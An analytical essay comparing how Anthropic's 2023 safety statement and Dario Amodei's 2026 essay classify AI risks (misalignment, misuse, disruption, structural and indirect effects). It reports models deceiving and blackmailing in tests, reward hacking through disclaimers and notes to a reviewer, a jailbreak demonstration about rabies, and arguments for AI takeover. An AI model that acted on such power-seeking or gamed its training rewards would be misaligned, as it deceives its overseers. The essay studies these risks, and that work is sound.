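# How Anthropic has divided the sources of AI risk, from its 2023 safety views to Dario Amodei's 2026 essay

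## The 2023 statement and its two sources of risk

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that researches the dangers of AI and sells large language models under the name Claude. These models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. In March 2023 the company published a statement that traced the dangers of AI to two sources: AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests, and the upheaval that rapid progress would bring to society. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", which lists five kinds of risk. The 2023 statement, which no individual signed, presents the company's views, while the essay presents Amodei's own.

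Former leaders of OpenAI, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), founded Anthropic in 2021. In January 2023 Anthropic began a limited test of Claude. In early February Google invested $300 million for about a tenth of the company, according to Mollman (2023) in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*. Anthropic published the statement, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), or Core Views, on 8 March. Six days later it opened Claude to a wider public, as it announced in *Introducing Claude* (2023). OpenAI presented GPT-4 at the same time, which somewhat overshadowed the news about Claude, as The Decoder noted in *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI*. Core Views is mostly a research agenda, but it also explains why Anthropic thinks it should exist.

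### Alignment, misuse and structure

An AI system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour conflict with what its makers and users want. Misuse occurs when a person uses a system to do harm, which can happen even if the system works perfectly.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts usually sorted AI harms into misuse and accidents, where an accident is any harm from a system that behaves in an unintended way. They thought this missed a great deal, because both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain, when a person misuses the tool or the machine fails. They proposed adding a structural perspective. Structural risk comes from the way a technology changes the environment in which people compete and make decisions, and it may have no single culprit. Their example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent but disputed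 reading, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and so helped cause a war that grew largely out of defensive moves and uncertainty. On this reading, the railways contributed to the war without being misused or malfunctioning. For AI, their examples include labour displacement, monopolistic markets, and surveillance that makes a country's nuclear missiles easy to find, which would tempt even a defensive government to strike early.

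### The forecast behind the worry

In 2023 Anthropic based its concern about AI risk on a forecast of rapid progress. It attributed improvements in AI systems to training data, computation and better algorithms. In the mid-2010s some of its future staff noticed that larger systems were consistently smarter, and guessed that the total amount of computation mattered most. The computation used to train the largest models was then growing about tenfold a year. In 2019 several members of the future founding team made the guess precise with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, training data and training computation.

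At the time, it seemed that progress might stall on multimodality (handling images as well as text, for instance), logical reasoning, speed of learning, carrying skills from one task to another, or long-term memory. By 2023, Anthropic judged that AI had overcome several of these obstacles, including the first two. Training a top model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was room to spend more. Models that help researchers write code had also begun to speed up AI research. If all this held, most or all knowledge work might become automatable before long.

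In a footnote quantifying the forecast, Anthropic attributed the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two OpenAI models, mostly to a 250-fold increase in computation. It guessed that the best models of 2023 used 50 times as much computation as GPT-3, and it expected a further increase of about 1,000 times over the next five years. From this it concluded that public facts supported a more than 10% likelihood that someone would develop broadly human-level AI within a decade.

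The estimate for computation is fairly moderate. A thousandfold rise in five years is about fourfold a year, well under the tenfold that Anthropic reported for the earlier period, and the estimate leaves out better algorithms. The inference from computation to ability is less certain. Anthropic acknowledged that it rested on intuition, writing that a jump of that size "feels to many of us" as if it could reach human level on most tasks, and said that its staff disagreed mainly about this intuition.

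The 10% figure for human-level AI within ten years is a lower bound that Anthropic thought an outsider could defend from public information. Elsewhere in the text, the company described its whole picture of rapid progress and enormous effects as "more likely than not", while allowing that work on AI might have biased its staff. The argument for safety research needs only the lower bound, because even a 10% chance would be reason enough to prepare.

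### Two sources, and how they compound

Anthropic argued that if progress is that fast, there are two common-sense reasons to worry. One is the technical alignment problem. People who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves have trouble spotting its bad decisions, just as a chess novice has very little hope of spotting a grandmaster's bad moves. If the system also pursues goals that conflict with their best interests, the consequences could be dire.

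The analogy explains why humans might fail to notice a problem, but it gives no reason to expect one, since a grandmaster could be playing on their side. Anthropic offered little more than hints that there would be a problem. It listed unintended behaviour in existing models: toxicity, bias, unreliability, dishonesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a stated desire for power. Some of these might foreshadow the problems of human-level systems. Other problems might appear only once a system could understand its place in the world or deceive people successfully, in which case experience with existing models would be a poor guide.

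Anthropic's other worry was disruption. Rapid progress would change employment, macroeconomics and power structures, both within and between nations, and Anthropic thought these changes could be catastrophic in their own right. It wrote almost nothing else about them, and did not estimate how many jobs would be lost, identify which institutions would break down, or describe how a government or company might gain power over others.

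Anthropic expected the two sources to compound in ways that are hard to anticipate. The one it described is that disruption makes it harder to build AI carefully. Rapid progress may set off competitive races, and corporations or nations in a race may deploy systems they have no good reason to trust. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already described a small case of the same mechanism. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Competition was therefore much of the cause of a failure that had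 looked technical. Anthropic feared the same thing among AI developers, with far more capable systems.

Anthropic mostly described how disruption could worsen the alignment problem, and said little about the reverse. It explained how competition could put misaligned systems into use, but on how such systems could worsen social upheaval, it only mentioned further chaos. The summary at the top of the statement lists disruption only under the point that nobody knows how to train AI systems to behave well, as a reason why untrustworthy ones might be deployed. Anthropic therefore named two sources of risk, but treated disruption both as a danger in itself and as something that aggravates the alignment problem.

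The same summary distinguishes two ways a hasty deployment could end in catastrophe, a distinction that the two-part scheme then drops. AI systems might strategically pursue dangerous goals, or they might "make more innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations". A system that misreads a radar signal, for example, has no goal that conflicts with anyone's. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would count both cases as accidents. In Core Views, innocent mistakes fit the start of the alignment passage, where Anthropic wrote of the difficulty of building "safe, reliable, and steerable systems", but they don't fit the passage's central sentence, which is about conflicting goals. Anthropic never returned to innocent mistakes as a topic. Intentional misuse gets even less attention. The phrase occurs once, in a description of the world in which alignment turns out to be easy.

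### How hard safety proves to be

That description concerns a separate question that Anthropic raised alongside the two sources of risk, which is how difficult it will be to develop advanced AI that is broadly safe. Anthropic declined to commit to an answer. It divided the range of difficulty, from very easy to impossible, into three scenarios and said what it would do in each.

In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI are already close to sufficient. In the first, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In the second, which Anthropic developed, a model criticises and revises its answers using written principles. Safety failures would then probably not cause a catastrophe, and the main remaining risks would be toxicity, intentional misuse, widespread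 automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic's work would matter less, and the company might turn to helping policymakers with structural risks, which it expected to be one of the biggest remaining sources of danger.

In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can avert it. Anthropic would try to identify the risks and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. It expected to make progress by refining methods like Constitutional AI if the problem fell in the easier part of this range, and thought its best chance in the harder part was to learn to understand what happens inside the models.

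In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than its makers, or dictate its values, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence that safety techniques fail and to sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a slightly less pessimistic scenario, the response might be to halt AI progress while safety research catches up. Because the pessimistic scenario could look just like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, Anthropic wrote that it should act as if it might be in the pessimistic one unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. It also promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards. Anthropic issued these commitments as its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and has since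 changed the policy's terms for pausing.

The three scenarios differ only in whether alignment proves easy, moderately hard or hopeless. Anthropic set out no similar range for disruption, the other source of risk. Disruption ranks higher in the easy scenario because misalignment is no longer a main concern there. The company didn't discuss what would happen to jobs and power if alignment were hard, although by its own account the disruption comes from rapid progress and would happen in that case too.

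Core Views does not estimate how likely each scenario is. On the forum LessWrong, where Anthropic staff posted the statement and took questions, one employee declined to give an official distribution but said the average view inside the company was close to "a uniform prior over possibilities", with little evidence so far to shift it. The employee added that a chance of about a third for the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying. Even so, the company was putting more effort into the easier scenarios, because research there could most easily raise the odds of a good outcome, for example from 20% to 30%.

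One commenter in that discussion found the even spread too convenient, because Anthropic could answer any objection to building larger models by pointing to some other scenario in which building them was fine. Anthropic's position has some merit, though, since an even spread may simply be honest when evidence is lacking.

The objection still applies to one activity, training ever larger models. A company can spread its research projects across scenarios, but training these models is a single course of action, which the company will have taken even if the pessimistic scenario turns out to be true.

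Later evidence has reassured some of Anthropic's researchers, but only partly. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models are mostly well aligned, but that little had yet ruled out the problem being as hard as the Apollo programme. His colleague Jan Leike was more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), where he called the problem increasingly solvable. Both were giving their own views, and they agreed that alignment had not yet been tested on models whose actions are too advanced for people to read and check.

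### Where the research went

Anthropic listed six areas of safety research, and five of them serve the alignment problem. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can follow, a little like reviewing the code of a suspect program. Anthropic hoped it would expose a model that behaves safely only to pass safety tests. Scalable oversight is the most direct answer to the chess problem. AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, so that a small amount of good human judgement can cover more cases. In process-oriented learning, trainers reward a system for following steps that humans understand and approve, rather than for reaching a result by any means. This should remove the reward for deception or for grabbing resources along the way.

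Work on generalization traces a model's outputs back to its training data. If a model plays the part of a deceptive AI, researchers want to know whether it is repeating text from that data or has acquired a lasting trait. To test for dangerous failure modes, researchers deliberately train properties such as deception into models too small to do harm, then measure how these properties change as models get larger.

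Only the sixth area, societal impacts, addresses disruption, and only briefly. The finished work Anthropic cited there covers unpredictable capabilities, offensive outputs, and bias and stereotyping, all of which concern what a model produces. Anthropic mentioned the study of economic effects in half a sentence, as work in progress. It listed no separate project on power structures, though it had named them among the things AI would disrupt.

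The list of research areas doesn't show how Anthropic divided its resources among them, and it leaves out the company's policy team. Jack Clark, who led that team, explained on LessWrong that the post was already long and that he couldn't fit policy in without it feeling "inelegant / orthogonal". His team briefed officials on the growth of AI capabilities, pressed for better safety measurement and answered requests for advice. Little of that work concerned employment or the balance of power, so adding it to the list would change little.

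Anthropic's scenarios provide a defence of the imbalance. The company aimed its research at the intermediate scenarios, where it thought safety work would make the most difference, and left open a later shift to structural risk if alignment proved easy. But it had also argued that disruption makes careful development harder. If so, waiting until alignment proves easy means neglecting disruption in the scenarios where it would do the most damage to alignment.

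### Bad people doing bad things

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher and software designer, found the statement unpersuasive. In his notes on Core Views, last updated on 7 April 2023, he complained that Anthropic had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, all of whom would gain from going faster. He had no faith in the societal impacts programme, and he doubted that interpretability would arrive in time to help with massive disruption. He also wrote that the two-part model seems to ignore completely the category of "bad people doing bad things", which worried him more at that moment than technical failures of alignment.

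"Completely" is too strong, because Anthropic named intentional misuse once and, in its section on societal impacts, mentioned research on how surprising capabilities "might be used in problematic ways". But the objection is right about the two categories. Misuse doesn't fit the alignment problem, which Anthropic defined by the difficulty of building steerable systems. An AI that helps a terrorist serves a goal that conflicts with nearly everyone's interests, but the terrorist wants it to be steerable. Misuse fits slightly better under disruption. A government that used AI to dominate its neighbours would change power structures between nations, although Anthropic described such changes as effects of rapid progress and not as anybody's plan. Neither category covers a lone person who wants to use a chatbot to kill.

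The gap wasn't due to ignorance of misuse. Four years earlier, Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described misuse as half of the prevailing division of AI risk. Clark, who helped edit Core Views, recalled in the same LessWrong discussion that he had already demonstrated a case of misuse to the Congressional AI Caucus. To show lawmakers how loose the safety of current models was, he got around Claude's safeguards so that it would play along when he asked how to make rabies airborne.

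Anthropic offered the two sources as its reasons for thinking AI "could be a risk to our safety and security", and misuse plainly fits that description. This is true even if Anthropic was writing about safety research and never meant to list every danger, and even though it said it saw no imminent concern in the systems of the day.

The 2023 statement mentions misuse only once, with two words in its optimistic scenario. That was the right place to raise it. The methods that make a model behave well can also make it behave badly, so the misuse of obedient models becomes a bigger part of the problem as alignment gets easier. Leike conceded in a 2026 footnote that an evil version of Claude, just as smart and capable of acting on its own, would be "pretty easy" to make.

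## How the 2026 essay sorts risk into five kinds

In its optimistic scenario of 2023, Anthropic assumed that alignment would be easy and listed the dangers that would remain, including misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes much the same assumption for four of his five kinds of risk, and the dangers Anthropic listed for its optimistic scenario make up most of his scheme.

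### A country of geniuses

Amodei began by defining the AI systems that worried him, reusing a definition of "powerful AI" from *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay about the technology's benefits. Powerful AI is a model, probably similar in form to existing large language models, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, from browsing the internet to ordering materials and directing experiments. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. It can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking questions when it needs to. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in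 a datacenter".

The model's other properties matter as much as its intelligence. A single brilliant model that only answered questions would be an excellent adviser. The risk from terrorists grows because anyone can rent a copy, and the risk from dictators grows because one owner can direct millions of copies. Workers are at risk because the model has nearly every mental skill they might retrain for.

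Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive in one to two years, or considerably later, and thought it very likely to come within a few years. This is a much bolder forecast than the one in Core Views, which gave human-level AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within a decade. He relied on the same scaling argument, and added that AI now wrote much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next generation of models. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 below 10%, but thought that was enough to justify preparing for it.

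Amodei then asks his readers to suppose that such a country really appeared in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. The country also thinks faster than everyone else, although Amodei is inconsistent about how much faster. He writes that AI systems can work hundreds of times faster than humans, but says the country can take only ten mental steps for every human one. He asks readers to imagine that they are the national security adviser of a major state and have to decide what to worry about.

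The adviser has five worries, and each becomes a part of the essay:

1. Autonomy risks. What does this country want, and if it is hostile, could it dominate the world?
2. Misuse for destruction. If its people follow instructions, like mercenaries, could terrorists use some of them to cause far more destruction than they could alone?
3. Misuse for seizing power. If a dictator or a rogue company built the country and controls it, could that owner come to dominate everyone else?
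4. Economic disruption. If the country threatens nobody and simply takes part in the world economy, could it still cause mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth?
5. Indirect effects. Could the rapid changes that follow from all its new technology destabilise the world in some other way?

Amodei thought a competent official would probably call this the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, remarked that Amodei didn't say which threat of a century ago he meant, though he may not have had one in mind.

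The business news site Quartz counted 12 mentions of the "country of geniuses" in the essay. It compared the essay to a threat assessment and also read it as a positioning statement. Casting the reader as a security adviser affects which risks seem important. Such an adviser looks for enemies, which suits the first three worries, but unemployment would normally be a matter for a finance ministry. The thought experiment also has only one country of geniuses, when several companies might each own one. Amodei conceded a different imperfection in the analogy, that the geniuses' motives could range from completely obedient to alien.

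### Removing one danger at a time

The adviser's five worries follow an order, starting with what the geniuses themselves want. Autonomy risk is the possibility that they will turn on humanity of their own accord.

To introduce misuse for destruction, Amodei supposes that developers have solved this problem and the geniuses do what people ask. Individuals and organisations all over the world rent them because they are so useful. Any danger must then come from the people who give the orders, and he looks first at individuals and small groups who want to cause mass harm.

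When he turns to misuse for seizing power, Amodei still assumes that the geniuses are obedient, but he changes who controls them. A small group might rent a few, but a government or large company might control the whole country of geniuses. He doesn't assume here that anyone has dealt with terrorism, because a dictator could try to seize power either way.

For economic disruption, Amodei sets aside the three security risks or assumes that people have solved them. The disruption comes simply from AI doing a great deal of work better and more cheaply than humans. The fifth kind, indirect effects, covers whatever can still go wrong after people have dealt with the economic problems too.

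This procedure has a clear advantage over a plain list. A reader who is certain that AI will always do as it's told can dismiss autonomy risk, but that certainty is no reason to dismiss the other four kinds, because Amodei already assumes obedient AI when he discusses them. The same reader could have entirely dismissed one of the two sources of risk in Anthropic's 2023 statement, and would have found little there about the other.

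The five risks aren't listed in order of severity or timing. Amodei wrote that seizing power is probably a substantially greater worry than destruction, although he discusses it later. He also expected AI to disrupt entry-level office jobs within one to five years, whether or not anyone had solved alignment by then. A government might also try to seize power with a system it doesn't fully control, and the procedure has no step for that combination.

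thezvi answered the adviser's questions one by one and found that most of them led back to takeover. If the country could take over the world, then anyone who controlled the country could do so too. Amodei would agree with that. But thezvi also argued that peaceful participation in the economy would amount to a takeover, because AI systems would soon control a growing share of the world's resources, and this mattered more than how wealth was divided among humans. That challenges the procedure, since it suggests that economic disruption can't be separated from autonomy risk. The objection needs a further premise, though. If the systems are obedient, the resources they earn belong to their owners. Control would pass to the AI only if the owners handed over so many decisions that their ownership meant little.

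His other complaint was that a country of geniuses would immediately start improving itself, so how the world would cope with it over several years is mostly the wrong question. Amodei does discuss this elsewhere in the essay. He thought AI might be only one to two years from building its successors without human help, and he feared that the leader in such a process might become difficult to catch. But the adviser's five questions treat the country's abilities as fixed, so the complaint is a fair criticism of the thought experiment, though not of the whole essay.

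### Why small actors destroy and large ones seize power

Misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power differ in both the size of the actor and the actor's aim. In footnote 29, Amodei explains why he pairs small actors with destruction and large ones with seizing power. To seize power, one actor must become strong enough to overcome everyone else, so the main concern is the strongest actors and those closest to AI. Destruction doesn't require that kind of strength when an attack is much easier to carry out than to stop. The defender then has to stop every attempt, so the risk depends on the number of potential attackers, and small actors far outnumber large ones.

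To illustrate the point about destruction with invented numbers, suppose that one person in ten million would release a deadly disease if they knew how. If a thousand people know how, probably none of them would do it, but if AI teaches a billion people, about a hundred would.

The pairing leaves out large actors who want destruction. Amodei says in another footnote that he will discuss state actors in the section on seizing power, but there he covers conquest and repression and never mentions a state releasing a disease. He may have thought such an attack unlikely, since he says elsewhere that even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks.

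AI has already been misused for state-sponsored espionage, which fits neither category well. Amodei uses it as his example of cyberattacks, which he discusses under misuse for destruction, but the actor is large, and spying is neither mass destruction nor a bid for world power. He gave cyberattacks one paragraph because he thought they were much less likely to kill people than biological attacks and that defenders had some hope of keeping up. Five months later, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed cybersecurity first among four risks for which he wanted mandatory testing. The others were biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the rest. He had changed his emphasis because Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, had shown how serious the risk to computer systems was.

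### What became of the 2023 items

The table sets the dangers that Anthropic named in Core Views beside the place that each has in Amodei's essay.

| Core Views (Anthropic, 2023) | The essay (Amodei, 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem: systems with goals that conflict with human interests | Autonomy risks | Kept, with a new name |
| Innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations | No category | Mostly dropped |
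| Intentional misuse, named only in the optimistic scenario | Misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power | Promoted and split |
| Disruption of employment and macroeconomics | Economic disruption | Promoted to its own category |
| Disruption of power structures within and between nations | Misuse for seizing power if someone uses force or coercion; economic disruption if wealth is enough | Split by method |
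| Structural risks, named only in the optimistic scenario | No category; parts appear under economic disruption and indirect effects | Scattered |
| Competitive races | No category; an obstacle to remedies | Moved |
| Toxicity and bias | No category | Dropped |
| Faster progress in other technologies, described as a consequence of AI | Indirect effects | Now a source of risk |
| Risks that compound on each other | Tensions between remedies | Moved and expanded |
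| Three scenarios for the difficulty of safety | No equivalent; Amodei rejects both extremes | Dropped |

Amodei expands misuse the most, giving two of his five categories to the bad people whom Matuschak had found missing from Anthropic's model. He also splits up disruption, a category whose 2023 description covered jobs, the wider economy and the balance of power in a single sentence.

Innocent mistakes have almost disappeared from the 2026 essay's list of risks. Amodei does imagine an AI that wrongly concludes it is playing a video game where the goal is to defeat all the other players, and so sets out to exterminate humanity, but that mistake leads to a sustained attack. The scheme has no category for a system that starts a war by misreading a radar signal once. Such a system isn't an autonomy risk, because its goals match its owners', and nobody is misusing it. Amodei's definition of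 powerful AI may explain the omission, since a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners should make few simple errors. But less capable systems will make them, and people may give those systems important jobs before powerful AI arrives.

In June Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which can kill many people when someone designs or operates them badly. The comparison comes close to describing accidents, but ordinary error isn't among the four risks he wanted testers to examine.

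The essay also gives little attention to structural risk. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Amodei considers that technology might expose a country's nuclear weapons, such as its submarines, but he treats this mainly as something a would-be conqueror could exploit. He mentions only in a footnote that governments might disagree about whether nuclear deterrence still works, and that this could make nuclear conflict less predictable. Such a war could start without a bad actor, but in the first three steps of his procedure Amodei looks for one, either the AI or the people who control it. By the time he reaches economic disruption, he has set security aside.

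### Two invented cases

An invented example helps show where the boundaries between the categories lie. Suppose an employee of an AI company secretly trains its best model to obey only him, and the model goes on serving customers until he gives it orders. The company would call the model misaligned, because it behaves in a way its makers don't want. But the model has no aims of its own, so the source of the danger is the employee. He is a single person, like the terrorists in misuse for destruction, but he wants control and has no wish to kill anyone. His case therefore belongs under misuse for seizing power. Amodei writes in footnote 29 that, for this category, he worries about those closest to AI as well as the most powerful, and hardly anyone is closer to it than this employee.

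The category is less helpful for choosing a defence. Most of Amodei's defences against seizing power, such as keeping advanced chips from China, are directed at governments. Looking inside a model for hidden aims and monitoring its behaviour in use are the methods most likely to expose the employee, and Amodei lists both under autonomy risks. One of his suggestions about seizing power does apply: companies might publicly promise not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

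In the second case, the owner of an AI company sells a small country a system that does the work of all its clerks. The clerks lose their jobs, the owner becomes immensely rich, and ministers start to write laws to suit the owner, who has made no threats. This case belongs under economic disruption, where Amodei discusses concentrated economic power separately. He distinguishes it from seizing power by the method, because governments disempower citizens by force or coercion, whereas here a small group controls policy through its influence, and citizens can't push back because the economy no longer needs their work. If the owner hints that the system might stop paying pensions if parliament raises a certain tax, that is coercion, and the case becomes misuse for seizing power, although the owner and the technology are the same and the result may be too.

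Amodei has placed similar cases on both sides of this line. In January he used the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century period of vast American industrial fortunes, as an example of concentrated wealth. In June, when warning about the use of AI to seize power, he cited the same period and the East India Company to show that companies can capture the state or become like states themselves.

### Indirect effects

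Amodei describes his fifth category as a catch-all for unknown unknowns, especially harm that follows from AI's successes. If AI compresses a century of scientific and economic progress into a decade, it may create problems faster than people can deal with them. He gives three examples.

One is rapid progress in biology. People might live much longer, become more intelligent or alter their bodies radically, and attempts to raise intelligence might also make people unstable or eager for power. Amodei is also uneasy about digital copies of human minds that run as software. thezvi misread him as saying that longer lives, rather than higher intelligence, might make people seek power, and found that idea closer to science fiction than anything prominent people worried about AI have said.

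Another is that AI might make everyday life unhealthy through ordinary business incentives and exchanges that people nominally agree to. Amodei sees early signs in suicides linked to AI, romantic relationships with chatbots, and "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that appear or worsen during long conversations with one. More powerful systems might invent a religion and convert millions, or most people might become addicted to them. An AI might also constantly watch a person and tell them what to do and say, leaving them with a good life but no freedom and no pride in what they achieved.

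The last example is human purpose. Amodei thinks people can find meaning without being the best in the world at anything, through stories and projects they love. But society would have to stop tying self-worth to economic value, and it might handle the change badly.

The catch-all makes the procedure safer to use, because without it a reader might conclude that a world free of rogue AI, terrorism, tyranny and mass poverty would need no further attention. It also leaves room for problems that nobody has thought of. It is much weaker as a guide to action, and it is the only part of the essay without a section on defences. Amodei suggests improving Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values and that Anthropic uses in training, so that Claude serves its users' long-term interests. Beyond that, he hopes that people can use trustworthy AI to anticipate and prevent these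 problems, which would require success against autonomy risk.

His examples are also fairly well known. thezvi called the loss of purpose obvious enough to count as a "Known Known". People have already begun to depend on chatbots, and Amodei cites some of the same evidence, AI psychosis and "AI girlfriends", in his discussion of seizing power to suggest how effective AI propaganda could become. A propagandist plans to influence people, though, while a company selling companionship may only want to keep its customers.

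In June Amodei divided policy into five areas: public safety, the economy, scientific innovation, the state and civil liberties, and leadership by democracies. Indirect effects had no separate heading. He discussed purpose together with job losses, and said that purpose was ultimately more important than income but that policy could not directly provide it. On biology, he now worried more that regulators would slow new treatments than that they would miss important risks.

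Even the catch-all category leaves out AI's environmental effects. *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, a commentary from the University of Illinois Chicago's law library, objects that Amodei was impatient with these effects and dismissed them as tired old hot-button issues. He used that phrase for whatever distracts policymakers from AI risk, and he wasn't discussing the environment. But he did write that water use by datacentres isn't significant, so the commentary is right that he judged it too small to include.

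### Remedies that pull against each other

Jeremy Kahn, the AI editor at *Fortune*, valued the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, as he said in the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026). Amodei admits that some of these remedies conflict. The main conflict, which Semafor also singled out, is between care and speed. Building AI carefully takes time, and democracies that take too long may fall behind autocracies. The military and intelligence tools that help democracies resist autocracies could also help their own governments become tyrannical. Overreacting to the threat of AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. And if AI causes mass unemployment, governments may have to deal with the other risks amid public anger or even civil unrest.

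In 2023 Anthropic worried that competition would make careful development harder. Amodei keeps that concern and adds that attempts to reduce one risk may increase another. The way he sorts the risks makes this hard to see. When he discusses seizing power, he has already assumed that AI does what its owners want, so democracies can build it as fast as possible without making it less safe. The danger of building quickly appears only when he drops that assumption, and he explains it fully only in the essay's closing part.

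If everyone slowed down, care and speed would conflict much less. In 2023 Anthropic was willing to consider a halt to AI progress if safety proved nearly impossible. By January 2026 Amodei considered stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. He argued that if one company stopped, others would soon build the same thing, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, autocracies would continue because no one could enforce a halt.

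He proposed instead to deny autocracies advanced chips and the equipment for making them. He thought this could delay them by a few years at most, because they would eventually build their own. Democracies could use part of that time to develop AI more carefully, while laws and industry standards restrained the race among their own companies. The plan depends on those laws, because companies racing each other could otherwise use up the extra time. Amodei acknowledged that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals of this kind. thezvi supported the limits on chips, but thought an aggressively adversarial approach was unlikely to end well and that Amodei had in effect committed himself to racing.

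By June, Amodei wanted more than the transparency rules he had recommended as a first step in January. He proposed that the government be able to block the release of models that fail safety tests, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. This would help with the race inside the United States, because a careful company would fall less far behind a hasty one. He still relied on controlling access to chips for the race with autocracies, and now proposed that a coalition of democracies share them among its members and withhold them from adversaries.

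He also suggested that a nation three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If so, the few years that chip controls might gain could give democracies overwhelming military superiority. Democracies could then use some of their lead to proceed more cautiously, but their governments would also have a strong reason to keep all of it, and would hold the kind of power that Amodei fears they might use against their own citizens.

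## AI systems acting on harmful goals of their own

In 2023 Anthropic said little about why an AI system's goals would conflict with people's, but Amodei concentrates on that question in 2026. He thinks a "country of geniuses" made up of AI systems would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it tried. Its lack of bodies would hardly matter, since it could use self-driving cars and robots, or persuade and pay people to act for it. The remaining question is whether AI systems would ever try.

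The 2023 argument rested on the difficulty of supervising AI systems, while Amodei's rests mainly on the difficulty of training them. Companies train a model on vast amounts of text and many tasks and then find out what it does, which Amodei compares to growing something rather than building it. He also has evidence that Anthropic lacked in 2023, when it regarded AI systems that could successfully deceive people as a future problem. By the time of the essay, Claude models had used deception and blackmail in laboratory tests, and one had noticed that researchers were testing it.

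### Neither impossible nor inevitable

Amodei rejects two opposite views. The first is that AI systems can't turn on people because companies train them to do what people ask. On this view, an AI system has no more source for a murderous impulse than a robot vacuum cleaner does. In a footnote, Amodei says he understands the AI researcher Yann LeCun to hold this view. He responds by listing behaviors that models have shown and no developer wanted, including obsession, flattery, laziness, deception, and cheating on tasks by hacking the software around them.

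In February 2026, Anthropic saw a mild example of how such habits arise. It was training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, when it noticed the model leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code. Some tasks had mentioned a reviewer, and the habit had spread to tasks that didn't. The model also repeatedly earned rewards intended for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These habits endangered nobody, but they came from the training that people who hold the first view rely on to produce good behaviour.

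According to the opposite view, training will inevitably produce AI systems that seek power. The argument, which is at least 20 years old, is that gaining power helps with nearly all of the varied tasks a model is trained on, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. The model therefore learns to seek power in general, either because it comes to want power for its own sake or because its way of reasoning about each task leads it to seek power as a means. It then treats the real world as another task and seeks power there too, at humanity's expense.

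Amodei thinks this argument about incentives is too vague to count as proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat theories about AI turn out to be wrong. It is especially hard to predict what a model will learn from millions of training environments. He also objects to a hidden assumption he sees in the argument, that a model must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal by whatever means work best.

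### Characters learned from text

Amodei's alternative starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of human writing. To predict the next line of a novel, it helps to know what a particular character would say. Amodei writes that models pick up a vast range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", in this way. Later training selects among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out a method from the goal alone. A model that has learned to finish its work honestly may not seek power even if it recognises that power would help.

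This makes power-seeking less certain but creates other ways for training to go wrong. Training data includes many stories about AI rebelling against humanity, and a model might take them as a guide to its own behaviour. It might carry a moral idea to an extreme, deciding for example that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals. It might also develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a human. Even a desire for power could be a character trait rather than a means to a goal, since some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything they would achieve as one.

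Anthropic tries to use the same mechanism to get Claude to adopt the good character described in its constitution. Amodei thought Anthropic could train Claude during 2026 to almost never go against the spirit of that document.

### The moderate claim

Amodei's own position is that models are unpredictable and develop many strange behaviours. Some of these will be coherent and persistent, and models are becoming more coherent as they learn to complete longer tasks. Some of the coherent behaviours will be destructive, at first to individuals and eventually perhaps to humanity. He sees the danger in the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability, and his argument does not depend on any particular story about how things go wrong.

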